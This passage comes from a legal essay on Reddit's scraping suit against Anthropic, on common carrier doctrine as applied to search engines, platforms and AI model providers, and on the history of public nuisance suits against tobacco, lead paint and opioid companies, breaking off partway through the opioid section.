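Reddit is in the same position with its users' posts. It sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in San Francisco Superior Court on June 4, 2025, and did not claim copyright infringement. Its five claims, all under state law, were breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously", according to Fortune (2025).

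In its *Motion to Remand* (2025), Reddit says its user agreement prohibits scraping and commercial use without its consent. It says Google and OpenAI have signed licenses that require them to remove posts when users delete them, and that Anthropic has not. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had blocked its crawler from Reddit since mid-May, but Reddit says its logs recorded more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots over the following months. For the trespass claim, Reddit alleges that the bots reduced its server capacity and harmed its service. It also says it pays its delivery networks by volume, so each bot request adds to its costs.

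Reddit's licenses with Google and OpenAI resemble the individual bargains Epstein expected, although the companies reached them without his property rule.

The load looks small, however. Even if all 100,000 visits came within one month, they would average about 3,300 a day, against 100,000 a day in *eBay*. Reddit has more than 100 million daily users, so if each opened only one page, the bots would account for about 0.003 percent of visits. The true burden could be much larger, because one visit may fetch many pages and Reddit also complains of scraping that began as early as December 2021. But on the figures in the motion, Reddit would need to show either that the visits came in damaging bursts or that other companies' crawlers together impose a real burden.

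No court has reached that question, because the parties have so far fought over copyright. Anthropic removed the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change what the suit was really about, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one of the Act's rights, such as the right to copy. A claim is not preempted if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Anthropic's removal notice described only four of the five claims as preempted, and Reddit's motion defended every claim except trespass. This suggests that Anthropic saw trespass as the hardest claim to present as copyright.

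Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court in a March 30, 2026 order. She held that Reddit's content was probably the kind of material copyright covers, but that every claim had an element beyond those of copyright infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the trespass and unjust enrichment claims both survived because Reddit accused Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards. Thompson also described the claims as arising in part from "technical trespass and server impairment".

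Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, cautions that such an order settles only which court hears the case. The judge wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but she was relying on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing on March 24, Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain". He also agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. That could matter for trespass, because a company that has permission to enter commits the tort only by exceeding that permission.

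A defendant can raise the same preemption argument again as an ordinary defense. Anthropic and Reddit argued for nearly two hours before Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco on August 12, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Anthropic had filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that a claim fails in law even if the alleged facts are true. It contended that all of Reddit's claims ultimately rest on the copying of public posts. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. According to Rijo, Anthropic had still not had to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits in late September.

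Nine days before that hearing, Reddit got a mixed result in New York in a separate suit against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping firm SerpApi. Reddit accuses them of taking its posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Mealey's, in *Judge* (2026), reported that the court let Reddit pursue claims that the companies had evaded technical measures protecting copyrighted material, but dismissed its state claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted by copyright law. Judge Thompson had allowed both kinds of claim. The facts differ, since copying Reddit's posts from Google puts no load on Reddit's servers. This suggests that a scraping claim may avoid preemption when the scraper accesses the plaintiff's own machines.

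### Atkinson's proposal

David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *In the Mood to Exclude* (2026) that courts should treat the website, rather than the server, as the property at stake. Most site owners rent space on someone else's server, so a rule about damage to servers protects the server's owner instead of them. Site owners do control their domain names, which a federal appeals court recognized as property in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) because a domain name is well defined and only the registrant decides where it leads. Atkinson treats the domain name as the website's front door. Another company may be able to copy the site's articles without depriving the owner of them, but only one person at a time can own the site.

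Atkinson's theory of harm depends on the word "value" in section 218 of the Restatement, which covers impairment of a chattel's value as well as its condition. According to an official comment, value can fall even when the physical condition does not change. He argues that AI scraping has this effect. A person who reads a site may see its advertisements, subscribe or recommend it to a friend, but a bot does none of these. If a chatbot then answers questions from the copied text, fewer people visit the site. He cites an estimate that only 360 clicks go to the open web for every 1,000 Google searches in the United States, though people also leave search pages without clicking for reasons unrelated to AI.

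Atkinson's proposal is narrower than Epstein's. It would give a claim only to website owners who use adequate technical barriers, such as services that detect and block bots, and only against scrapers who deliberately get around them. He compares a website to a backpack whose owner lets friends look inside but can still refuse a stranger. Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, has argued that someone who publishes on the web without requiring a login opens the site to everyone. Atkinson roughly accepts that rule for criminal law, but thinks a civil claim should require less.

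He believes *Hamidi* leaves room for this because the court considered only the computers, not the value of a website. Some of the facts help him. Hamidi broke no barrier and used Intel's email for its intended purpose, while the scrapers Atkinson describes get past barriers and use websites for purposes they weren't built to serve. *Hamidi* also doesn't bind courts outside California.

The reasoning in *Hamidi* is harder to overcome. Justice Brown quoted the comment on value that Atkinson relies on, but she was dissenting. The majority said that Hamidi's messages had not impaired the "quality or value" of Intel's system, and it refused to count losses caused by what the messages said rather than by their effect on the machines. The harm Atkinson describes has a similar weakness. The crawler's visit is a step toward that harm, but most of the loss comes later, when readers get their answers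 from a chatbot instead of the website. The website would lose the same readers if the AI company had obtained the text from a licensed archive or another site.

At least one California ruling weighs more directly against Atkinson. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, the plaintiffs accused the defendants of accessing and copying, without authority, computer files that contained their private legal and medical information. The court held that this was not a trespass to chattels, because the files remained intact and the plaintiffs could use them as before. If copying confidential medical records without permission is not a trespass to chattels, copying public web pages is unlikely to be one. Atkinson could answer that those plaintiffs were not running a business whose value fell, but he would still need a court to accept lost business as harm to property.

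Copyright law may also preempt trespass claims against scrapers. Reddit's claim avoided preemption in federal court because Reddit complained of evaded safeguards and burdened servers. Atkinson would base the claim on readers lost to a product built on copied text instead of on burdened servers, but that harm is close to what copyright law already regulates. His requirement that the scraper evade a barrier may supply the extra element that a state claim needs to avoid preemption. A website could rely on server load to make its claim look less like copyright, but it would have to prove that the load was heavy enough to matter.

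Atkinson reports that none of the initial claims in more than 80 lawsuits against AI companies was for trespass to chattels, and he blames courts for weakening the tort. Reddit's complaint, an exception to his count, pleads the traditional harm of reduced server capacity, so a court could find for Reddit without accepting any of Atkinson's theory. The objections that Lemley and Hunter raised in 2003 would also apply to his version of the tort, because a right to turn away Anthropic's crawler would also allow a site to turn away a small search engine or a university researcher. Atkinson would allow exceptions. The California court thought the legislature was better suited to make choices of that kind, and mentioned robots like the one in *eBay* as something the legislature might regulate.

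## Common carriers, from railways to search engines and AI models

Common carrier law requires certain businesses to serve everyone, whereas trespass to chattels helps owners keep people out. Since about 2020, state officials and some scholars have argued that the largest internet platforms should count as common carriers. In 2026 a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, proposed a similar duty for companies that sell access to AI models.

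### What a carrier owed

The common carrier doctrine comes from medieval England, where some trades counted as "public callings" and had to serve anyone who asked. An Ohio appeals court reviewed this history in a June 2026 ruling on Google, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* reprints much of that review. In the first reported case, from 1348, a ferryman had overloaded his boat on the River Humber and a customer's horse drowned, so the dispute was about care, not refusal of service. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt said a traveler could sue a blacksmith who refused to shoe his horse, or an innkeeper who had room but turned him away.

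A carrier had to charge a reasonable price and deliver the goods safely. The duty of safe delivery was unusually strict, since the carrier had to pay for goods lost on the way even if it had been careful, unless an act of God or the king's enemies had caused the loss. Judges feared that carriers would otherwise conspire with thieves and that an absent owner could hardly prove it.

The duty to serve always had exceptions. A carrier could turn away someone who would not pay, a violent passenger or a dangerous parcel, and it could refuse anyone when it was full. Judges decided which refusals and rules were reasonable, and their decisions reflected the prejudices of their time. In 1867 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a railway could make Black passengers sit apart from white ones.

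A business could also owe some of these duties without the others. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), a telegraph operator sent "buy" instead of the code word "bay", and a wool dealer lost more than $20,000. The Supreme Court said that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike, as railways did, but did not have to guarantee messages the way a carrier guaranteed goods.

### Who owes the duty

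Courts have never agreed on what makes a business a common carrier. Under the most widely used test, a business is a common carrier if it holds itself out to the public as willing to serve everyone. Ohio also requires it to transport people or property for hire. The holding-out test is weak because a business can choose whether to meet it. A company that selects its customers one at a time is a private carrier with no duty to treat them equally, so a firm can avoid a rule against discrimination by discriminating openly from the start.

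Another test is market power, because a traveler with one ferry to choose from needs more protection than one with ten. But the law required medieval inns and smiths to serve everyone even though they often had competitors, and it requires the same of taxis now. A town's only newspaper has considerable market power, and it can still reject any article it likes.

The broadest test is whether a business is "affected with a public interest", a phrase from the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen large grain warehouses, which handled much of the Midwest's harvest. Illinois had capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days, and the warehouse owners said the cap took their property without due process. The Court upheld it, reasoning that owners who put property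 to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it. Justice Field dissented, objecting that this reasoning would let a legislature fix the price of almost anything.

Field correctly predicted where the test would lead. In 1934 the Court upheld a minimum price for milk in *Nebbia v. New York* and said there was no closed class of businesses affected with a public interest. Since then that phrase has placed little limit on what a legislature may regulate. But it has never given judges a way to decide which businesses to regulate when the legislature has passed no law, and Ohio's case against Google later depended on that difference.

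### Railways, telephones and broadband

Common law did relatively little to govern the industries that people now cite as models of common carriage. Judges agreed that railways were common carriers, but a farmer whom a railway had overcharged had to pay first, then sue and prove what a reasonable rate would have been. A carrier's duty to the public was also limited. In the *Express Cases* (1886), parcel companies that had long sent their goods and messengers on passenger trains sued when railways began to exclude them. The Supreme Court held that a railway had to serve the public but did not have to give rival parcel businesses the same facilities it gave its own.

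Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. It required just and reasonable charges, prohibited undue preferences, made railways publish their rates and created a commission to hear complaints. In 1906 Congress also barred railways from hauling most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could favor its own coal.

Telephone users had some early success in court. In 1885 Nebraska's highest court ordered a telephone company to connect a lawyer it had quarreled with. But national regulation again came from Congress, which put telegraph and telephone companies under the railway commission in 1910 and moved them to the new FCC in 1934. The FCC could hear complaints, review rates before they took effect and order changes to them, powers that a judge deciding one customer's lawsuit mostly lacked.

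The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike, shows how much a carrier's duties depend on the wording of a statute. Those duties apply to "telecommunications services" but not to "information services", terms Congress defined in 1996, when most internet users connected through a telephone line. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's neutrality rules because the agency had imposed carrier duties on companies whose services it classed as information services. The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, and the same court upheld that decision. Under a new president the FCC reversed itself in 2017, and the court largely upheld that too. In 2024 the agency returned to the 2015 classification.

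Courts could accept both answers because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. On January 2, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit interpreted the 1996 definitions itself, held that broadband is an information service, and set aside the 2024 rules. Federal net neutrality would now need a new act of Congress or a contrary ruling from the Supreme Court. California's net neutrality statute remains in force because courts had earlier refused to block it.

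### Justice Thomas and the platform laws

Internet providers move other people's data, but social media companies also choose what to show. The effort to treat them as common carriers began with a dispute over Donald Trump's Twitter account. He had blocked critics while president, and lower courts held that this violated the First Amendment. By April 2021 he had left office and Twitter had banned him, so in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* the Supreme Court vacated the ruling as moot. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Twitter, a private company, had far more control over the conversation than the president had. He saw "a fair argument" that some platforms resemble common carriers closely enough that legislatures might limit their right to exclude people.

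Florida and Texas passed laws that year limiting how large platforms moderate content. Florida's law prohibited platforms from banning political candidates, required them to apply their rules consistently and restricted how they ranked posts by or about candidates. A platform that banned a candidate for statewide office faced fines of $250,000 a day. Texas's law, House Bill 20, prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Republican leaders wanted to combat what they saw as bias against conservatives, a complaint that grew after platforms suspended Trump following the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade associations whose members include social media companies, sued to block both laws.

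The federal appeals courts disagreed about the carrier argument. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that platforms exercise editorial judgment in moderating posts. It said a state cannot strip a company of First Amendment rights "merely by labeling it a common carrier", as quoted by EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose brief the court borrowed from. According to the magazine Reason, the court also noted that interactive computer services are not common carriers under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It found nine of the twelve disputed provisions probably unconstitutional and let three disclosure rules stand.

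Four months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law. Judge Andrew Oldham reasoned that platforms hold themselves out to the public, offer everyone the same terms without individual bargaining and have become central to public life, so a state may require them to serve people without discrimination. The second judge in the majority did not join that part, so the carrier theory had only one judge's vote even in the decision that did the most to advance it. She agreed with the rest of his opinion, in which Oldham treated removing a post as conduct that a state can regulate.

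### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

The Texas law was in force only briefly, because the Supreme Court had already reinstated a block on it in May 2022 by five votes to four (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Reinstates Injunction Against Texas Social Media Law*, 2022). The Court then took up both cases as *Moody v. NetChoice*, and on July 1, 2024, all nine justices agreed to set aside both appeals rulings. The trade associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than its application to one company. To win, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds of the largest platforms, and had not asked how the laws might apply to private messages, email or payment apps.

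Five justices nonetheless agreed on guidance about those feeds. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company that gathers other people's posts into a single product, under its own standards, is engaging in expression, and that a state may not interfere just because it would prefer a different mix of views. This undercut the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. The majority did not discuss whether platforms are common carriers, and Justice Samuel Alito criticized the omission in an opinion joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. The Court also did not address feeds that respond only to what a user does online, without any content standards.

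Florida tried to use that gap when the case returned to the trial court. It argued that algorithms choose posts mainly to hold users' attention, without human judgment. Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected the argument in his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), because people write the standards and build the algorithms that incorporate them. He concluded that the First Amendment applies to "mixed curation", his term for selection partly by human judgment and partly by algorithm or AI. He added that a platform whose dominant activity is keeping users engaged might have to accept regulation that other speakers would not.

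Hinkle also found a practical problem with equal treatment in a ranked feed. Florida prohibits platforms from making posts by or about a candidate more or less prominent than other content. He called compliance "literally impossible", since every post in a feed must sit above or below another. A railway, by contrast, can charge two farmers the same rate per ton. The state's lawyers answered that chronological order would satisfy the law, although the statute doesn't say so.

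Hinkle still did not strike the law down, because *Moody* required a fuller comparison of its constitutional and unconstitutional applications. He set a trial without a jury for September 2026, according to *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026). In Texas, the challengers filed a new complaint in August 2025. CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that *Moody* rejected the state's claim that platforms lack editorial rights, and that the law is invalid as a whole under the Court's comparison test.

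### Ohio v. Google

Ohio tried to get the same result without a statute. On June 8, 2021, two months after Thomas's opinion, Attorney General Dave Yost asked a court in Delaware County to declare Google Search a common carrier or public utility under Ohio common law. Law & Crime noted that the complaint relied heavily on Thomas. Yost was concerned more with commerce than with politics. He said Google steered people to its own travel, shopping and review services. In the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Files Landmark Lawsuit to Declare Google a Public Utility* (2021), he argued that the owner of a railroad, electric company or cellphone tower has to "treat everyone the same".

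In May 2022, the trial judge dismissed the public utility claim but let the common carrier claim continue, a decision Yost announced as the first of its kind. The same judge ruled for Google without a trial in August 2025. According to extracts in *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)* (Goldman, 2025), he found that Google carries nothing, because the user's internet provider moves the question to Google and the results back, as the state had conceded.

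Yost appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reported that Presiding Judge Andrew King asked at the April hearing whether a win for Ohio could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, since they also decide what to tell users. The appeals court ruled for Google on June 8, five years after Yost filed the suit. All three judges agreed that Google Search met neither half of Ohio's definition of a common carrier.

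A carrier takes someone's property and delivers it substantially unaltered. The court accepted for argument's sake that Google might owe a duty to pass along a user's query fairly. But Ohio was complaining about the results, which Google assembles after the user asks, using its own index and ranking. A telephone company, by contrast, transmits what callers say without composing it.

The court also held that Google does not offer its service to the public indifferently, partly because search is free. Judges had traditionally enforced equal treatment by reviewing a carrier's prices. With no price to review, a court would have to regulate the order of Google's search results instead.

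This second reason is weaker than the first. Discrimination by carriers was never only about price, and a railway that gave one shipper faster trains at the same rate could violate the 1887 Act. Google also has paying customers, its advertisers, though Ohio was not suing on their behalf. The better part of the argument is that nobody knows what equal treatment would mean for search results. A search engine ranks some pages above others, so a judge who ordered Google to stop favoring its own hotel listings would still have to decide where to rank them.

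Ohio's remaining argument was that Google's dominance had made its business affected with a public interest. The court answered that *Munn* concerns what a legislature may do and does not authorize judges to impose carrier duties on their own. It added that federal law might preempt a state common-law rule because the FCC has long classed search engines as information services. It also said that a duty to carry, rank or display speech would probably violate the First Amendment.

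Politics does not easily explain the ruling. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had mocked the suit from the start, notes in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* that King had worked for Yost and was seeking the Republican nomination for the state supreme court. The day before the decision, Yost had left office to join Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal organization. Goldman guessed that the attorney general's office would not think the case worth pursuing without Yost.

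Goldman also pointed out that the judges repeatedly told Ohio to take its concerns to the legislature, even though their First Amendment reasoning would apply to a statute as well. The judges did suggest that a narrow law on transparency or proven harms might survive.

### The scholars' disagreement

Eugene Volokh had made a more limited case for common-carrier treatment than Ohio's. In *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021), he argued that a platform acts much like a telephone company when it hosts a page that people deliberately visit or subscribe to, and he thought a state could probably require it to host all lawful views there. But he argued that a platform speaks for itself when it recommends posts, and that a state could not dictate those choices. Volokh had also co-written a 2012 paper for Google defending its right to choose its search results. His position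 therefore fits both *Moody*, which concerned feeds, and the defeat of Ohio's suit.

Adam Candeub, who became the FCC's general counsel in 2025, sees common carriage as a bargain. In *Bargaining for Free Speech* (2020), he points out that telegraph and telephone companies accepted a duty not to discriminate and in return were largely free of liability for what customers said over their lines. Section 230, enacted in 1996, gives platforms a similar freedom without a matching duty, and he thinks Congress could ask for one. The bargain is hard to defend as a description of Section 230, which also protects platforms when they remove material, something Congress wanted to encourage. It is more persuasive as a proposal for a new law, though the First Amendment would limit what Congress could demand in exchange.

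Christopher Yoo, in a 2021 article on common carriers and the First Amendment, found problems with every historical test for common-carrier status. He objects to the holding-out test because a company can change its status by changing its terms. Ashutosh Bhagwat, in *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers* (2022), argues that platforms would fail that test anyway because their terms have always excluded some lawful speech, such as nudity or harassment. Supporters of common-carrier status reply that platforms accept almost everyone as a customer, and that a railway is still a carrier if it publishes a list of forbidden parcels.

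Blake Reid goes further in *Uncommon Carriage* (2024), arguing that common carriage has no coherent definition and that a judge who asks whether a company is a carrier will find precedents for either answer. He wants lawmakers and courts to debate particular duties and their effects instead of the label. Net neutrality is good evidence for his view, because for a decade broadband's legal category changed whenever control of the FCC changed, even though the cables' function stayed the same.

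Ganesh Sitaraman and Morgan Ricks defend the older law in *Tech Platforms and the Common Law of Carriers* (2024). They argue that both sides have paid too little attention to what the cases required. Carriers had a good deal of freedom to refuse customers for good reason, so a carrier duty would not force a platform to accept everything. They also think judges could apply the common law to platforms without a statute. The Ohio court has since rejected that idea for search engines, though its ruling does not bind other states. The point about refusing customers matters more for AI.

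### Equal access to AI models

Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, and Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argue for extending these duties to AI in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). They focus on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. A startup that makes a coding or medical tool usually sends each request to a model owned by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and pays for the answer. Ramzanali and Wheeler cite an estimate that such payments exceeded $37 billion in 2025, about three times the previous year's total.

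The three providers also sell their own applications, so they compete with their customers. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to its Claude models. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Wheeler want Congress or the states to prohibit providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers because they compete with them, or using customers' data to build copycat products. The rule on customers' data is a modern form of the carrier's duty of care, and American telephone companies already face a similar limit on how they use information from rival carriers.

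Their proposal avoids some of the problems that defeated Ohio. Providers normally charge for access to a model per unit of text, so a regulator can compare what different customers pay. They publish those prices and let most developers sign up online, which looks like holding oneself out to the public. The proposal also concerns who gets service and on what terms, while Ohio wanted to change what the service showed people.

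A judge would still find it hard to reach this result through common law. A model composes an answer, which is even further from carrying someone's property than showing a page of links to other people's websites. The *Express Cases* also weigh against this result, because Windsurf's complaint resembles that of the parcel companies. It is not obvious that the providers have the power of a railway with the only line into town, since developers can use several models at once and some models are free to download. A statute, which Ramzanali and Wheeler ask for, is the more realistic route.

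Even with a statute, price discrimination would be difficult to police. Suppose a provider charges outside developers $10 per million words and sells its own coding tool for $20 a month. A heavy user generates four million words a month, which cost the provider $16 in computing, so the provider earns $4. A rival serving the same user at the same price would pay the provider $40 and lose $20. Yet the provider has refused nobody and charges every outside customer the same rate. A regulator would have to decide what the provider should charge its own product, which means examining its costs and the discounts hidden in a flat subscription. Railways that owned mines posed a similar problem, and in 1906 Congress responded by separating the two businesses. Ramzanali and Wheeler do not go that far. They say providers may build applications, and that the problem is providers using their position against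 competitors.

A lawsuit over Windsurf's access would scarcely have begun before the dispute ended. OpenAI's purchase fell through within weeks, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access. Anthropic's founder had also said that the company was short of computing capacity, and innkeepers have always been allowed to turn guests away when full. A useful rule would need a regulator who could act within days and check whether an AI company was really short of capacity.

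### The editorial objection, and dangerous customers

Providers would probably argue that a duty to serve violates the First Amendment. Their models follow standards that people at the company wrote, and under *Moody* and Hinkle's ruling, using an algorithm to apply such standards does not remove their protection. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is the company's speech. If it is, a law about its content would face the same scrutiny as the Florida and Texas laws.

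A law about which customers a provider must serve is easier to defend. Requiring a provider to sell to Windsurf on ordinary terms doesn't change what Claude writes. The best precedent for the providers is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. A provider could argue that it would also have to write for a customer against its will. But the designer objected to the message of the custom sites she would have to create, and a provider that answers millions of automated requests for anyone with a credit card would have trouble showing that it objects to the message of one competitor's requests.

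Safety is a more serious problem. Providers refuse customers who use models to write malware, run fraud or seek help with weapons, and a duty to serve everyone would make that harder. The old law allowed such refusals, as Sitaraman and Ricks emphasize, but it assumed that the carrier could do little to discover danger. In 1866 Wells Fargo, the express company, carried an unmarked case from New York to San Francisco. The case leaked, and when workers opened it with a mallet and chisel, the nitroglycerine inside exploded and killed them. The Supreme Court held in 1872 that the company was not negligent, because a carrier need not know what is in a package unless it has reason to be suspicious.

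An AI provider can inspect nearly everything, and the public increasingly expects it to. That expectation can conflict with limits on moderation. In June 2026, the Florida attorney general's office was suing OpenAI for failing to protect ChatGPT's users from harm while defending, in Hinkle's court, a law that limits how platforms may moderate what users see. The two positions are compatible if one law protects political opinions and the other protects teenagers. But a company will refuse fewer requests if it must justify each refusal, and more if it must pay for every harmful answer.

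The inspection problem is harder when the customer is another business. The provider may not be able to identify the users of a startup that resells access to its model. If the startup does not check for misuse, the provider may have good reason to cut it off. But if the startup also competes with the provider, cutting it off looks like an abuse. Ramzanali and Wheeler's commentary does not discuss this case.

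A statute could address part of the problem by prohibiting certain reasons for refusal, such as competition, and leaving providers free to refuse for any other. That would protect safety decisions, but it would also encourage providers to call every refusal a safety decision. A regulator could test that excuse by asking whether the provider applies the same rule to itself. A provider would have difficulty defending a decision to cut off a rival for not verifying its users' identities if the provider's own coding tool required only an email address.

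## Public nuisance against products and social media

A government that sues for public nuisance can ask a court for something close to new regulation without going to the legislature, which is where Ohio's judges told the state to take its complaints about Google. Since the 1990s, states, cities and school districts have brought these suits against companies that sold cigarettes, lead paint, opioids and e-cigarettes, and more recently against social media companies. The plaintiffs have collected tens of billions of dollars in settlements, although appeals courts have overturned or cut the largest judgments won at trial.

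### From blocked roads to a general standard

In twelfth-century England the Crown prosecuted people who built on royal land or across the king's highway. Judges later treated other annoyances as crimes of the same kind, such as fouling a river or running a stinking trade among houses. Because these crimes harmed the king's subjects in general, royal and local officers dealt with them, and someone who merely had to take a longer road because the highway was blocked could not sue. In a 1535 case, the judge Fitzherbert argued that a rider who fell at night into a trench across the highway should be able to sue because he had suffered more than everyone else. Later judges adopted the idea, and public nuisance became a tort as well as a crime.

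New Mexico's 1963 nuisance statute is part of the state's criminal code, but any public officer or private citizen can bring a civil suit under it to end a nuisance. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court listed the kinds of nuisance that the state's courts had dealt with before, including a dance hall whose patrons left litter and bad smells, a horse corral in a residential area, a smoky junkyard, and a sewage plant that contaminated the groundwater.

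Most American courts now start from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the legal summary they also use for trespass to chattels. Under it, a judge may find an interference with a public right unreasonable if it significantly affects public health, safety, peace or comfort, if a statute or regulation prohibits the conduct, or if the effect is lasting and the defendant has reason to know that it is significant. An early draft by William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the time, would have covered only conduct that was already a crime. Lawyers who wanted to use nuisance against pollution persuaded the American Law Institute to adopt the looser standard, which it published in 1979.

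A public right belongs to everybody in common, so interfering with many people's private rights does not by itself create a public nuisance. The Restatement gives the example of a polluted stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if it closes a public bathing beach or kills the fish in a navigable river, because everybody had the right to swim or fish there. It is not a public nuisance merely because it stops fifty or a hundred landowners on the banks from using the water on their own land.

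Many courts also ask whether the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm when the harm occurred. A factory owner can shut a valve, but a paint company has no right to enter the houses where people used its paint decades earlier. This requirement has mattered more than any other in product cases, and states disagree on whether to impose it.

### What a government gains

A government that sues for nuisance brings one case on behalf of the public. It can use statistics to show that a company contributed substantially to a harm across the population, without proving that the company made any particular patient ill. Some defenses that work against individuals are also weaker against a government. Cigarette companies had beaten almost every smoker who sued them, largely by persuading juries that smoking was the smoker's own choice, but a state government had made no such choice. Time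 limits on lawsuits are often less of an obstacle too, because a nuisance continues until someone ends it.

The remedy, called abatement, can be very expensive for companies. Abating a nuisance once meant removing it, for example by clearing a blocked road. In newer cases, judges have ordered companies to pay into a fund that the government spends on inspections, medical treatment or education. Unlike damages, which compensate for past losses, the fund pays for future work, and a California appeals court has held that a government suing on the public's behalf cannot use it to recover money it has already spent. Abatement is an equitable remedy, meaning that judges design it to suit the case, so a judge usually sets the amount without a jury.

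### Tobacco

Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what the state had spent on smoking-related illness through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people. Public nuisance was one of several claims. Other states followed with their own combinations of claims, often including consumer fraud and antitrust. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies were to pay about $206 billion, also over 25 years.

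The doctrine had won little support in court. In 1997 the federal judge in Texas's case dismissed the nuisance claim, finding no support in Texas decisions for such a broad definition of nuisance. The states' bargaining power came from their claims as a whole and from embarrassing internal documents.

The agreement changed the companies' conduct. They stopped advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and the largest raised prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the signing, which discouraged smoking, especially among teenagers. But the agreement didn't require the states to spend the money on health, and most states spent the majority of it on other things. Lawyers concluded that a group of governments could win through a settlement what no judge had ordered.

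### Lead paint

The federal government banned lead paint in homes in 1978, but old paint still flakes into dust that damages children's brains. In 1999 Rhode Island sued the companies that had made the lead pigment. The first jury could not agree. In 2006 a second jury found Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and Millennium Holdings liable, and the state proposed a cleanup that would have cost them about $2.4 billion.

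The Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed the verdict in July 2008 and held that the trial judge should have dismissed the case at the start. The court reasoned that each poisoned child had suffered a private injury at home, and that even many such injuries did not violate a public right. The companies also no longer controlled the paint by the time it hurt anyone. The court pointed to the state's lead laws, which make landlords responsible for keeping homes safe.

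California cities and counties brought nearly the same case and won. In early 2014, after a trial without a jury, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the state's Court of Appeal upheld liability but limited the cleanup to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not show that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. The trial court then recalculated the fund at $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the suit began.

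The two courts disagreed about what the companies had done wrong. Rhode Island's judges looked at the paint, which the companies no longer controlled, while California's looked at the advertising, which the companies had controlled. The California judges asked whether the companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In California, a company is liable if it helped create the nuisance, even if others did more. The 2026 ruling against Meta relies on *ConAgra* for this rule and for the idea of an abatement fund.

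### Opioids

About three thousand local governments sued the companies that made, distributed and sold prescription opioids, and a federal judge in Cleveland, Dan Polster, took charge of most of the cases. Oklahoma went to trial first, in state court, after dropping its other claims against Johnson & Johnson and relying on nuisance alone. In August 2019 the state judge ordered the company to pay $572 million for one year of abatement, then reduced the award to $465 million after finding an arithmetic error.

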